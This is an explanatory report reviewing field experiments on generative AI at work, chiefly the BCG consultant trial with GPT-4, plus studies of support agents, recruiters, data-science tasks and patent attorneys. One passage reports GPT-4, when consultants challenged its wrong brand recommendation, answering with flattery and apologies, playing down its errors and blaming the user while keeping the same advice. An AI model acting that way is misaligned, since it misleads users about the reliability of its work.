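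Fewer agents left their jobs when they had the assistant. Among those with less than six months' experience, the share leaving each month was about 10 percentage points lower than the roughly 25% who left without it. Turnover is expensive in this industry, where by one estimate 60% of agents leave each year and replacing each one in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000.

The evidence that the assistant reduced turnover is weaker than the evidence that it raised productivity. The researchers could not compare the same agent's turnover before and after getting the assistant, because a person leaves a job only once. If managers gave the assistant to people they expected to stay, turnover would have been lower among those agents anyway. The data also do not distinguish agents who resigned from those the company dismissed.

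### One company, and the agents who trained the tool

The results come from one tool at one company, where agents did a narrow job and often answered the same kinds of questions. Those conditions suit a model that learns from past chats. If a company changes its products often, such a model could keep recommending solutions that no longer work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or hiring either. They calculated that the company could handle the same number of problems with about 12% fewer working hours, but better support might also lead more customers to ask for help. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so faster agents may have earned more at first. Managers warned that this might not last, because companies often raise their targets when too many people meet them.

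The best agents have the most reason to object to the assistant, because it learned from their chats and their colleagues became more productive, while they gained almost nothing themselves. If the best agents increasingly accept suggestions instead of working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have fewer good new examples to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this. Agents who started later, with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started early. But most of the rollout happened within a few months, which is probably too short for such a decline to appear. The researchers suggest that companies may need to reward people for the training data they produce. One manager told them that some contact centers already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

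## Management consultants: gains on eighteen tasks and losses on one

The consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* used GPT-4, which, unlike the support agents' assistant, had no special training in their work and would answer almost any question. About half of the consultants did work that suited GPT-4, and the others did a task that the researchers had designed to make it fail.

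Dell'Acqua and colleagues released a working paper in September 2023 and published a revised version in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Several figures changed between the two versions, including the best-known one.

Boston Consulting Group's chief executive emailed junior consultants to invite them to take part in an experiment. Of the 852 who filled in a first survey, 758 finished the experiment, which took five hours in May or June 2023. They were volunteers, so they may have been keener on AI than their colleagues. The researchers assigned 385 of them to work on a product launch and the other 373 to answer a question about a clothing company's brands. Within each group, they randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write good prompts.

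Consultants who made an honest effort got credit towards their annual bonus unless they were in the bottom 5%, and supervisors learned who was in the top 20%. Of the consultants with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the effect of access should be close to the effect of use.

### Launching a shoe

For the baseline, the product-launch group spent half an hour inventing a new drink without AI. They then had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions for an imaginary footwear company. They had to think of at least ten shoes for a neglected market, choose one, describe a prototype, divide the market into segments, and write slogans, a memo to the boss and a press release. For the last question, they had to outline a 2,500-word article about the whole process. An executive at a real footwear company confirmed that these steps closely matched how that company launches a product.

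| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |

On average across the two AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, or nearly two more out of 18. They reached the last task in 25.1% less time, and their grades were about 32% higher. Their answers were better on all 18 questions. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task gained more, but those in the upper half also improved.

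The researchers measured the time saving by how soon people reached the final question, because nobody could leave before the 90 minutes were up. They had made that question long enough to fill the remaining time. The time limit probably makes the saving look smaller than it was, since many people without AI evidently ran out of time.

The grades of consultants with and without GPT-4 overlapped little. According to the paper's rank statistics, a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 had a higher average grade than a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time. For consultants who also received the overview, the figure was 98%.

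The gain was roughly three standard deviations, which is not comparable with the gain of less than half a standard deviation in Noy and Zhang's writing trial. Each consultant's grade is an average over as many as 18 answers, so luck on single answers mostly averages out and the consultants' grades lie close together. The same gap therefore equals more standard deviations than it would if each grade came from a single text.

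### Why 40% became 32%

The headline figure in the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* was a 40% rise in quality. That version averaged two graders' marks for each answer, and the published version averages three. With the new marks, the gap between people with and without AI shrank from about 1.65 points to 1.39 and the average without AI rose from 4.10 to 4.38, both of which lower the percentage.

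The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers. Its scores showed a gap of about 1.28 points, nearly as large as the gap in the human graders' scores, but its average for the people without AI was 7.10, so the increase was only 18%. As in the writing trial, the gap in points is easier to interpret than the percentage.

Ten business students graded the answers, and they often disagreed about individual ones. Their agreement averaged 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the harshest grader gave an average mark of 4.0 and the most lenient 7.1. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of this noise, but it would not remove any bias that all the graders shared. For example, business students might be impressed by confident prose about shoes that a designer would find dull.

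To test this, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited design students who had experience with footwear. Five of them rated the ideas from the first question one at a time, judging only creativity and ignoring spelling and grammar. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored 12% higher than ideas from those without it, or 14% higher if the consultants had also received the overview. Three of the same graders then marked the answers to all 18 questions, and the gains were 36% and 39%, larger than those the business students had found.

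The regrading makes it unlikely that the result depends on graders who know nothing about shoes. The smaller gain on single ideas suggests that GPT-4 helped more with the assignment as a whole, including its memos and marketing copy, than with the originality of each shoe. The regrading can't rule out that designers and business students both like fluent text. AI users made fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, but adjusting for them hardly changed the gap.

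### Copying and sameness

The 2023 version also includes an analysis of how much of GPT-4's text people kept. For each answer, the researchers looked through the consultant's whole session for the most similar reply from GPT-4. They counted the changes to single characters that would turn one text into the other, and calculated

share kept = 1 − number of changes ÷ length of the longer text

Consultants typically changed little of the AI's answers. The most common average share kept was about 0.87, equivalent to changing 130 characters in a 1,000-character reply. Consultants who had seen the overview kept even more, and those who kept more got better grades.

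*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, Boston Consulting Group's own account of the experiment (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), concludes that people's attempts to improve GPT-4's drafts made them worse. That would match the writing trial, in which participants added little or nothing to the chatbot's text. But the experiment did not randomize who edited the drafts. A consultant who thought hard about an answer, refined it through five rounds of prompts and pasted in the last reply would also count as having kept nearly all of GPT-4's text. The working paper acknowledges that its measure cannot distinguish this consultant from one who pasted in the first reply.

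The consultants with GPT-4 also produced ideas that were more alike. As in the support study, the researchers used a language model to score how close texts were in meaning, comparing each shoe idea with those of everyone else in the same group. Candelon and colleagues estimated that ideas from people with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse. The most similar ideas came from 100 separate ChatGPT sessions with no consultant involved.

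Whether this matters depends on what a company wants from its staff. A company that needs one decent idea from one consultant is better off with GPT-4. If it collects ideas from 50 consultants in the hope that one will be exceptional, it may get many similar shoe ideas if they all use GPT-4. The grades can't show whether GPT-4 helps in that case, because they measure the average quality of the ideas, not the quality of the best one.

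### The brand case

The other 373 consultants advised the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words. It had to name the one brand Kleding should invest in to increase its revenue, give reasons, and suggest practical steps. They had a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with people at the company.

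The interviews include details that change how the spreadsheet's figures should be interpreted, although the spreadsheet appears complete on its own. A consultant who uses both sources chooses a different brand from the one GPT-4 recommended. In an invented example, the children's brand might have grown fastest only because of a clearance sale that a store manager mentions in passing. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), explains that GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

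| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Grade for the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Of the 244 people with GPT-4, about 159 (65.2%) chose the correct brand, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. This is a drop of 19.3 percentage points. Candelon and colleagues report it as a fall of 23% because they divide the drop by the level without AI (19.3 ÷ 84.5 = 0.23). The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 34.8%.

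A rough 95% confidence interval for the drop, calculated from the published figures, runs from 11 to 28 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the loss, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

About 85 of every 100 consultants would have been right alone, and about 19 of those 85 ended up wrong with GPT-4. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to everyone, it therefore misled about 23% of those who would have been right without it. If some consultants got the right answer from GPT-4 by writing better prompts, fewer people received wrong advice, and a larger share of them must have accepted it. In a follow-up on the same case, the most accurate consultants did the core analysis themselves and used GPT-4 only for support, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*.

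Lack of time can't explain the wrong answers. People with GPT-4 finished with about half of their hour unused, although the firm rewarded quality, not speed. Those who had only GPT-4 spent 18% less time on the case than people without AI, and those who had also seen the overview spent 30% less.

In this half of the experiment, the overview included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for such problems. Yet people who had GPT-4 and the overview were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident.

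The evidence that the overview did harm is weak. If the overview had made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about eight times in a hundred, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the customary 5%. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 22 points to a gain of one, so the overview is unlikely to have helped by more than about a point.

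### Wrong answers that read better

Business students and consultants from the firm graded how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was, without knowing which brand was correct. Notes written with GPT-4 scored 18% higher than notes written without it, and 25% higher if the writer had also seen the overview. The 2023 version calls this measure "recommendation quality". The published version calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is more accurate because a note could get full marks while recommending the wrong brand.

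AI improved the grades of both right and wrong notes. Without AI, notes that named the correct brand averaged 5.95 and notes that named a wrong one averaged 5.33. Among the wrong notes, grades were 1.8 points higher with GPT-4 and 1.4 points higher with GPT-4 and the overview. Adding either increase to 5.33 gives a grade of about 7, so a typical wrong note written with AI seems to have been more persuasive than a typical right note written without it.

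That comparison is less reliable than the others, because only 20 people without AI got the answer wrong. Random assignment also does not make the groups in it comparable. The 20 were probably among the weaker consultants, whereas the wrong notes in the AI groups also came from people who would have been right without AI and who may write better. The comparison across all the notes avoids this problem, and it showed a gain of between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

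Among notes written without AI, a muddled argument was a weak sign of a wrong answer. If some staff had used GPT-4, a manager who relied on that sign would be badly misled and would have to go back to the interviews to find out who was right.

GPT-4's text may have persuaded the consultants as well as the graders. Many participants told Candelon and colleagues informally that they found its reasons very convincing. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a later analysis of 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers on the brand case. The researchers had a log of 4,339 prompts and sorted the replies by type of appeal. When consultants asked for justification, the replies offered more statistics in support of the same brand. When consultants pushed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same.

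This analysis shows what GPT-4 wrote, but it is weaker evidence of how the replies affected people. Consultants were not randomly assigned to challenge GPT-4, and no comparison group used a chatbot that answered in neutral language. A consultant who gave in after three challenges might have given in after one. The education writer Stephen Downes also objects that a model asked to validate an answer will defend it, much as a person would. On that view, the flattery matters less than how the consultants phrased their questions. The trial itself supports the more limited conclusion that AI made notes more persuasive whether or not they were right.

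### Is there a correct brand?

Downes also doubts that the brand case has a correct answer. Real companies often have several defensible strategies, and a business student might reasonably defend one against a professor's judgment. If the "correct" brand were only the researchers' opinion, the 19-point drop would measure disagreement with them rather than error.

The results without AI are good evidence against this objection. People guessing among three brands would agree with the researchers a third of the time, but 84.5% of participants without AI agreed, so the files must point fairly clearly to one brand for a careful reader. Everyone in the experiment worked for the same firm, though, and its senior staff had designed the case, so some of the agreement could come from a shared way of approaching such problems. Even so, GPT-4 led people away from the conclusion their colleagues would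 have expected, which would matter to the firm.

### What one failing case can establish

The researchers deliberately made the brand case hard for GPT-4, adapting it over several rounds from the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews and testing it on the model beforehand. One of them, Ethan Mollick, wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, that they had used the blind spots of AI to get a wrong but convincing answer. In Fortune (2023), the team described the problem as complex enough that GPT-4 would make errors.

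The 19-point drop therefore measures the effect of AI on a task that a skilled team chose to expose a weakness in the model, so it does not estimate the average effect of AI on business problems. Preregistration doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't limit how researchers choose a task. The registered plan also didn't include the idea of a frontier.

One example is enough to show that such tasks exist, regardless of how the researchers found it. To learn how common they are, researchers would need to sample tasks from consultants' real work without first checking how well the AI does on them.

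The eighteen tasks on which AI helped were steps in a single project, done by the same people about the same shoe. If GPT-4 is good at inventing and marketing consumer products, it will do well on most of them for the same reason, so counting eighteen gains against one loss is misleading. The researchers in effect tested two projects and chose each for its expected result. They also had a second case like Kleding, about whether the company should focus on its own stores, its franchises or its website, but everyone did it without AI because it served as the baseline.

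Whether AI is worth using depends on how common such tasks are. Suppose AI raises a firm's success rate by 5 percentage points on ordinary problems (a made-up figure) and lowers it by 19 on problems like Kleding's. The firm's overall success rate rises only if fewer than about one problem in five is like Kleding's (5 ÷ 24 = 0.21). Nobody knows the real proportion for consultants or anyone else.

Such problems may have been fairly rare even in 2023. The researchers write in the working paper that GPT-4 was so capable that they had difficulty designing a task on which skilled people would consistently do better. This is mild evidence at best, because the task also had to have one right answer, fit into an hour, contain all the necessary information, and be easy enough for most consultants. Much of a consultant's work meets none of these conditions. For instance, a model could fail at a project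 that depends on knowing the client's politics, but such a project would be of no use in an experiment.

The study also supports its central idea less directly than the name "frontier" suggests. Different people did the shoe and brand tasks. Graders scored the shoe task, which had no correct answer, on quality, while the main result for the brand task was whether the answer was right. The claim that the two tasks were about equally hard for people rests mainly on the judgment of those who designed them.

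The best evidence that AI's usefulness is uneven comes from within the brand case. In the same notes, access to GPT-4 made the consultants' arguments more persuasive but their choice of brand less accurate. Access was randomly assigned, so both effects are equally well supported. If the graders had marked only the writing, the brand case would have looked like another success for AI. AI may also have reduced accuracy on the shoe tasks without the graders noticing, because they could easily have missed a mistaken claim about competitors or customers.

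### Would a newer model solve it?

All of these results come from GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not report running the brand case on a newer model, even in the version published in 2026.

The closest evidence comes from *Bridging AI and Business*, in which Malberg, Grigorev and colleagues gave ten language models 37 questions about eight similar business cases. Eight of the models did well enough to pass a case interview for a job. Kleding also began as an interview case, so current models can probably solve it. However, the researchers in the consultant trial had adapted it to defeat an AI, which makes it a harder test than an interview meant for people.

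Some newer benchmarks test the ability that GPT-4 lacked. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, checks, among other things, whether a model finds requirements hidden across several files and reaches the right conclusions. When Claude Fable 5 led the ranking, it cost more than $31 per task on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about four cents. None of the cheapest models came close to the best results. A problem like Kleding's could therefore be inside the frontier only for firms that pay for the strongest model.

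The frontier also differs between models of similar strength. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* compares eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 223 tasks from professional work. Only two tasks were passed by all eight models, and 110 were passed by none. Another 44 were each passed by only one model, which was often not the one with the best overall score. GPT-5.4, for example, passed 21 tasks that the top scorer failed.

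Those models are no longer the newest, and they worked without a person to correct them. Benchmark designers also tend to pick tasks that models find hard, so the 110 failures, like the single failure on Kleding, are poor evidence of how much ordinary work AI can't do. The small overlap is more useful to know about, because a consultant who has learned from experience where one model goes wrong may have to start again after switching to another, even if the new one is better on average.

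## Tasks at the edge of AI ability: what workers misjudge and what helps

GPT-4 led some consultants to the wrong answer on the brand case when they would have been right on their own. One explanation is that trust builds up over many tasks. A model does well on the first tasks a worker tries, so the worker relies on it more and checks it less. Then the worker gives it a task that looks like the others but lies outside the frontier. The answer is wrong but as well written as the earlier ones, and the worker accepts it.

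Even diligent workers can over-rely on AI in this way. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found two small slips has good reason to think checking the next one would waste time. But a low average error rate is misleading when errors cluster on particular kinds of task and the worker can't tell which.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people take less care when their AI is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website, and each screened 44 applicants for a software job based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's math, so he knew which applicants were good enough.

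The experiment randomly assigned each recruiter to work alone or with an algorithm whose recommendations were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The two imperfect algorithms were prediction programs, not chatbots. Recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was, and they practiced on 12 applicants with feedback. The table covers the other 32 applicants and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each figure for recruiters with AI is the average without AI plus the estimated effect.

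| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per applicant | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed it more often than those with the 75% one, and spent much less time on each applicant. But they took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The gap arose because the weaker algorithm slowed people down, so "falling asleep" is not quite the right description.

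The evidence that the stronger algorithm led to worse decisions is thin. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, a gap that would arise by chance about half the time. The difference is clearer only in the score that also counts recruiters' confidence, and there it is borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time. He also notes that the instructions described the stronger algorithm in warmer words, so the wording may have mattered more than the accuracy figure.

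Collins also points out that recruiters using the 85% algorithm would have scored about ten percentage points higher if they had accepted all its recommendations. By a rough calculation from the averages, they followed about half of its wrong recommendations and rejected about a fifth of its right ones. Because the algorithm was usually right, the rejections caused more of their errors. The same calculation implies that recruiters with the 75% algorithm followed only about one in twenty of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe, so these shares are only a loose guide. Still, recruiters using the 85% algorithm seem to have followed too many wrong recommendations and rejected too many right ones.

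### When checking is worth the time

Suppose AI brings a gain *G* on each task inside the frontier and a loss *L* on each task outside it, and a share *s* of tasks is outside. If a worker can't tell the two kinds apart and uses AI on everything without checking, then

average gain per task = (1 − *s*) × *G* − *s* × *L*

This is positive only when *s* is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If AI saves 10 minutes on a task inside the frontier, and a missed mistake takes 30 minutes to fix, the limit is 10 ÷ 40, or 25% of tasks.

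If the worker spends *c* minutes checking each answer, catches every wrong one, and then does those tasks without AI, the average gain becomes (1 − *s*) × *G* − *c*. Checking beats not checking when *s* is above *c* ÷ *L*, and beats working without AI when *s* is below 1 − *c* ÷ *G*. With a three-minute check, those limits are 10% and 70%. The worker therefore gains most by accepting answers unchecked when fewer than 10% of tasks are outside the frontier, checking them when the share is between 10% and 70%, and working without AI when it is higher.

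Few checks catch every wrong answer, so the last row of the table shows the minutes saved per task if the check catches only half of them.

| Share of tasks outside the frontier | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 8.0 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −22.0 |
| Three-minute check that catches every error | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Three-minute check that catches half | 5.8 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −13.0 |

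Without a check, AI is worth using until 25% of tasks are outside the frontier. A check that catches half the errors raises that limit to 28%, and a perfect check raises it to 70%, so how good the check is matters far more than whether the worker does one.

Workers also have to estimate *s* from the errors they notice. If 15% of tasks are outside the frontier but a worker notices only a third of the resulting mistakes, the worker will estimate 5%. The worker then stops checking and saves 4 minutes per task, when a reliable check would have saved 5.5. Software developers have similarly misjudged how much AI speeds them up.

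Even a worker who judges the risk correctly may check less than the employer would like. Dell'Acqua models this mathematically. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking always finds the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8. If the algorithm is wrong 25% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 0.75 on average, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If it is wrong 15% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 0.85, so the recruiter doesn't check and 15% of decisions are wrong. The employer, who doesn't bear the effort of checking, therefore gets worse decisions with the more accurate algorithm.

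That prediction holds only if careful people are very accurate. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so extra care could not help much, which may be why the two algorithms led to such similar results. The model better describes the brand case, where people who did the analysis themselves were usually right.

### Asking the model is a weak check

Many consultants on the brand case checked GPT-4's answer by asking GPT-4 itself. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh describes how Steven Randazzo and colleagues grouped 244 consultants who used GPT-4 by the way they worked. About 60%, the "cyborgs", went back and forth with the model at every stage. Another 27%, the "self-automators", handed over nearly the whole task. The remaining 14%, the "centaurs", did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 for specific help.

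The centaurs chose the correct brand most often. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, one centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically copied all the files into one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted the result unchanged. The cyborgs questioned GPT-4 much more than the self-automators did but were less accurate than the centaurs.

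The chat logs suggest why. Walsh reports that, besides adding statistics and flattery, GPT-4 sometimes played down errors or blamed the user when challenged. In one reply it apologized for the confusion and added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". When the model has misread the interviews, its next reply usually rests on the same misreading. The consultant gets more text to evaluate but no new evidence, whereas ten minutes with the interview notes could have exposed the mistake.

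The consultants chose their own way of working, so the comparison doesn't prove that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Strong analysts may prefer to do their own analysis. There were also only about 34 centaurs.

### Creating content and making decisions

The brand case and the recruiter experiment both asked people to choose among fixed options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at whether working jointly with AI suits such decisions less well than it suits writing or drawing. They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted the 370 results from these experiments to standard deviations and averaged them.

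| Performance of people with AI | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – on creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
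| – where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which people can leave to the AI while they supply the ideas. In a typical decision experiment, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

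Choosing well between one's own answer and the AI's takes skill at the task. In one set of experiments in the review, the same kind of AI help was 73% accurate on two tasks. People sorting bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

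The brand case doesn't fit that explanation. The consultants were much better than GPT-4 at choosing the brand, so by the averages in the table they should have gained from working with GPT-4. One difference is that the bird program was right on many photographs that people got wrong, while GPT-4 could add almost nothing to the consultants' own judgment. GPT-4 also gave a persuasive argument for its answer, whereas the bird program gave little more than a label. In addition, the consultants faced a single case and never learned how they had done.

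The results behind these averages vary greatly between experiments, and almost none of the experiments can have used GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Whether a task involved creation was also not randomized. In practice, many assignments involve both creating something and making a decision, as in the brand case, where AI improved the writing but made the decision worse.

### Data science for people who can't code

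That review included only experiments that reported how people and AI each did alone, so it leaves out tasks that neither can do without the other. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested tasks close to that description. They gave Boston Consulting Group consultants, most of whom reported no coding experience, problems the firm would normally give to a data scientist. Data scientists at the firm and researchers at OpenAI designed the problems so that GPT-4 could do and explain much of the work but needed a person's input at several points.

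The three tasks in BCG (2024) were writing Python code to merge and clean datasets, building a model that makes predictions, and checking statistical analyses that ChatGPT had produced. Each consultant got two at random and had 90 minutes for each. Beforehand, the AI group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, and the control group had 20 minutes on resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. For comparison, 44 data scientists did the tasks without AI.

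Consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. BCG reports that they came within 12 points of the data scientists on statistics, so the control group was about 32 points behind. ChatGPT users who already knew some coding matched the data scientists on coding and statistics. A large gap with the data scientists remained on prediction, although ChatGPT helped people find modeling techniques they hadn't known about.

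These gains may be misestimated because only 487 of the 986 consultants who took part submitted work on the tasks. If struggling consultants gave up more often in one group than in the other, the comparison is off by an unknown amount. A 49-point gain is probably too large for this to explain entirely, but the smaller gains are less certain.

After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the AI group did no better than the control group. This doesn't show that the AI group learned nothing, because the control group had also spent up to three hours on the same problems with good learning resources, and both groups may have learned a little. Three hours is also a short time to learn data science.

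When participants had to guess which problems ChatGPT could solve, those who had just used it guessed less accurately than the control group and overrated it more. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that using AI raises trust in it, because participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. The consultants had watched it write code they couldn't write themselves, and they seem to have concluded that it was good at most things. Using AI on tasks where it helps may therefore make people worse at recognizing tasks where it doesn't.

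### Why AI helped here and hurt on the brand case

GPT-4 couldn't do the three data-science problems by itself, so they were outside the frontier, like the brand case. AI still raised workers' scores on all three.

The most important difference between the two trials is probably how well people could do the tasks without AI. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) write in *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* that the earlier trial used tasks workers could complete on their own, while this one used tasks beyond their abilities. Bad advice can do a lot of damage to the results of someone who is right 85% of the time, but almost none to those of someone who can't write a line of Python, for whom even a flawed program may be an improvement.

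GPT-4 also failed in different ways on the two sets of tasks. It could give a complete answer to the brand case, but the answer was wrong. On the data-science problems it got stuck or needed guidance partway through, so the consultants had to stay involved. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, but a memo recommending the wrong brand looks finished. In the statistics task, the consultants had to find ChatGPT's mistakes, so they couldn't assume its output was correct.

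Scoring may also have contributed, since the choice of brand was either right or wrong, while scoring in percentage points presumably gave credit for partly finished work. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment.

The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, warns that even employees who score higher on such tasks may not know enough to check work outside their field. Experts set the problems and graded the answers in the trial, but in a real project a consultant might hand over a merged dataset with thousands of missing rows without realizing it.

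### Remedies that researchers have tested

Short training has not worked well. The prompting overview didn't help workers on the brand case, and the 20 minutes of training in the data-science trial didn't prevent overconfidence.

Designers of AI tools have put a lot of effort into showing the AI's reasons or its level of confidence, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Reasons can help a worker find a mistake, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

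Another approach is to divide a task between the AI and the person in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments in the review tried this. In those three, people and AI together did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could well be negative. Fixed roles also require someone to know where the frontier is, which workers misjudge.

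Combining separate answers avoids that problem. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used more than 2,100 written medical cases, with diagnoses from medical professionals and five leading AI models. In simulations, combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those from people or AI alone. The benefit was greatest on open-ended questions with many possible answers, where two sources are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

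A simulation can't show how doctors would behave once they had seen the AI's answer. But the method suggests writing down an answer before asking the model. On the brand case, most consultants would then have seen that GPT-4 disagreed with them and had a reason to go back to the files, though some would still have accepted its answer. Writing an answer first takes up most of the time that AI saves, so it suits decisions where a mistake would be serious.

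Dell'Acqua raises the possibility of deliberately giving people a weaker AI to keep them alert. His results make this unattractive, because the 85% algorithm alone did better than recruiters with either imperfect version. Collins suggests that describing a good algorithm more modestly might be enough to keep people alert, and would let the employer keep using it. He also argues that employers should leave recruiters out of simple predictions like these. Neither idea has had a trial.

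The same is true of the advice from the chat-log study. Walsh suggests asking for neutral replies, checking facts outside the chat, and having a second AI criticize the first one's output. A second AI seems the most promising for large volumes of work, since different models often fail on different tasks. But it would add little if it missed the same errors, and people might trust an answer more because another model had approved it.

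### What workers keep when the AI is gone

A worker who stops doing a task may also lose the ability to check it, though the trials so far don't show that this always happens. Support agents who had used their assistant for a few months kept some of their speed during outages, and practice with a writing tool improved people's later unaided writing, but the data-science consultants showed no measurable benefit.

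How people use the AI may explain part of the difference. According to Walsh's account of the study of 244 consultants, centaurs deepened their knowledge of business analysis by asking targeted questions. Cyborgs learned a good deal about working with AI but little about business, and self-automators gained neither kind of knowledge. These findings reflect what the consultants seemed to learn, based on observing one task and interviewing them afterwards. The researchers did not test what they could do later.

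Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a much longer trial published in October 2026, randomly assigned some practicing patent attorneys to use AI routinely for three months. AI improved the quality of the work at all levels of seniority. At the end, senior lawyers who had used AI also showed better judgment than those who had not, which goes against the idea that relying on AI must weaken skills.

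Junior lawyers who had worked with AI showed no gain in skill on average, but more of them got high scores and more got low scores than juniors who had worked without it. Some apparently learned from the AI's work while others let it do the work for them, though the scores alone can't confirm that. A firm that looked only at its juniors' documents would have seen improvement everywhere and could not have told who was falling behind.

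## Why less experienced workers usually gain more, and when they do not

*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, reports that in the trial with patent attorneys, AI improved the assisted work of juniors more than that of seniors. Weaker writers and newer support agents also gained most. Economists call this narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers skill levelling. According to Cruces and colleagues, earlier technologies often favored highly educated people, and AI has also favored them in a few trials. Some of the evidence for levelling comes from a comparison that could show levelling even if AI helped everyone equally.

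### A finished answer or raw material

Suppose an AI can produce a finished answer of quality *a*, and a worker alone would reach quality *h*. If the worker can tell which is better and submits that one, then

result = the larger of *a* and *h*

gain = the larger of 0 and *a* − *h*

In a simple model, each worker submits the better of their own answer and the AI's. If the AI's answer is worth 6 out of 10, a worker who would have scored 3 gains three points, one who would have scored 5 gains one, and one who would have scored 7 gains nothing. In this model, a weaker worker never gains less than a stronger one. If the AI's answer is worth 7 or more, all three workers get the same score.

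If the strongest of the three can't tell which answer is better and submits the AI's, their score falls by one point. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites a law-exam experiment with a similar result, where the weakest students gained a great deal from AI and the strongest did worse.

On other tasks the AI provides only raw material, such as advice, ideas or a draft with mistakes in it, and the worker has to choose, correct and combine. Suppose that using this material well adds *B* points, using it badly costs *C* points, and a worker uses it well in a fraction *k* of cases. Then

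average gain = *k* × *B* − (1 − *k*) × *C*

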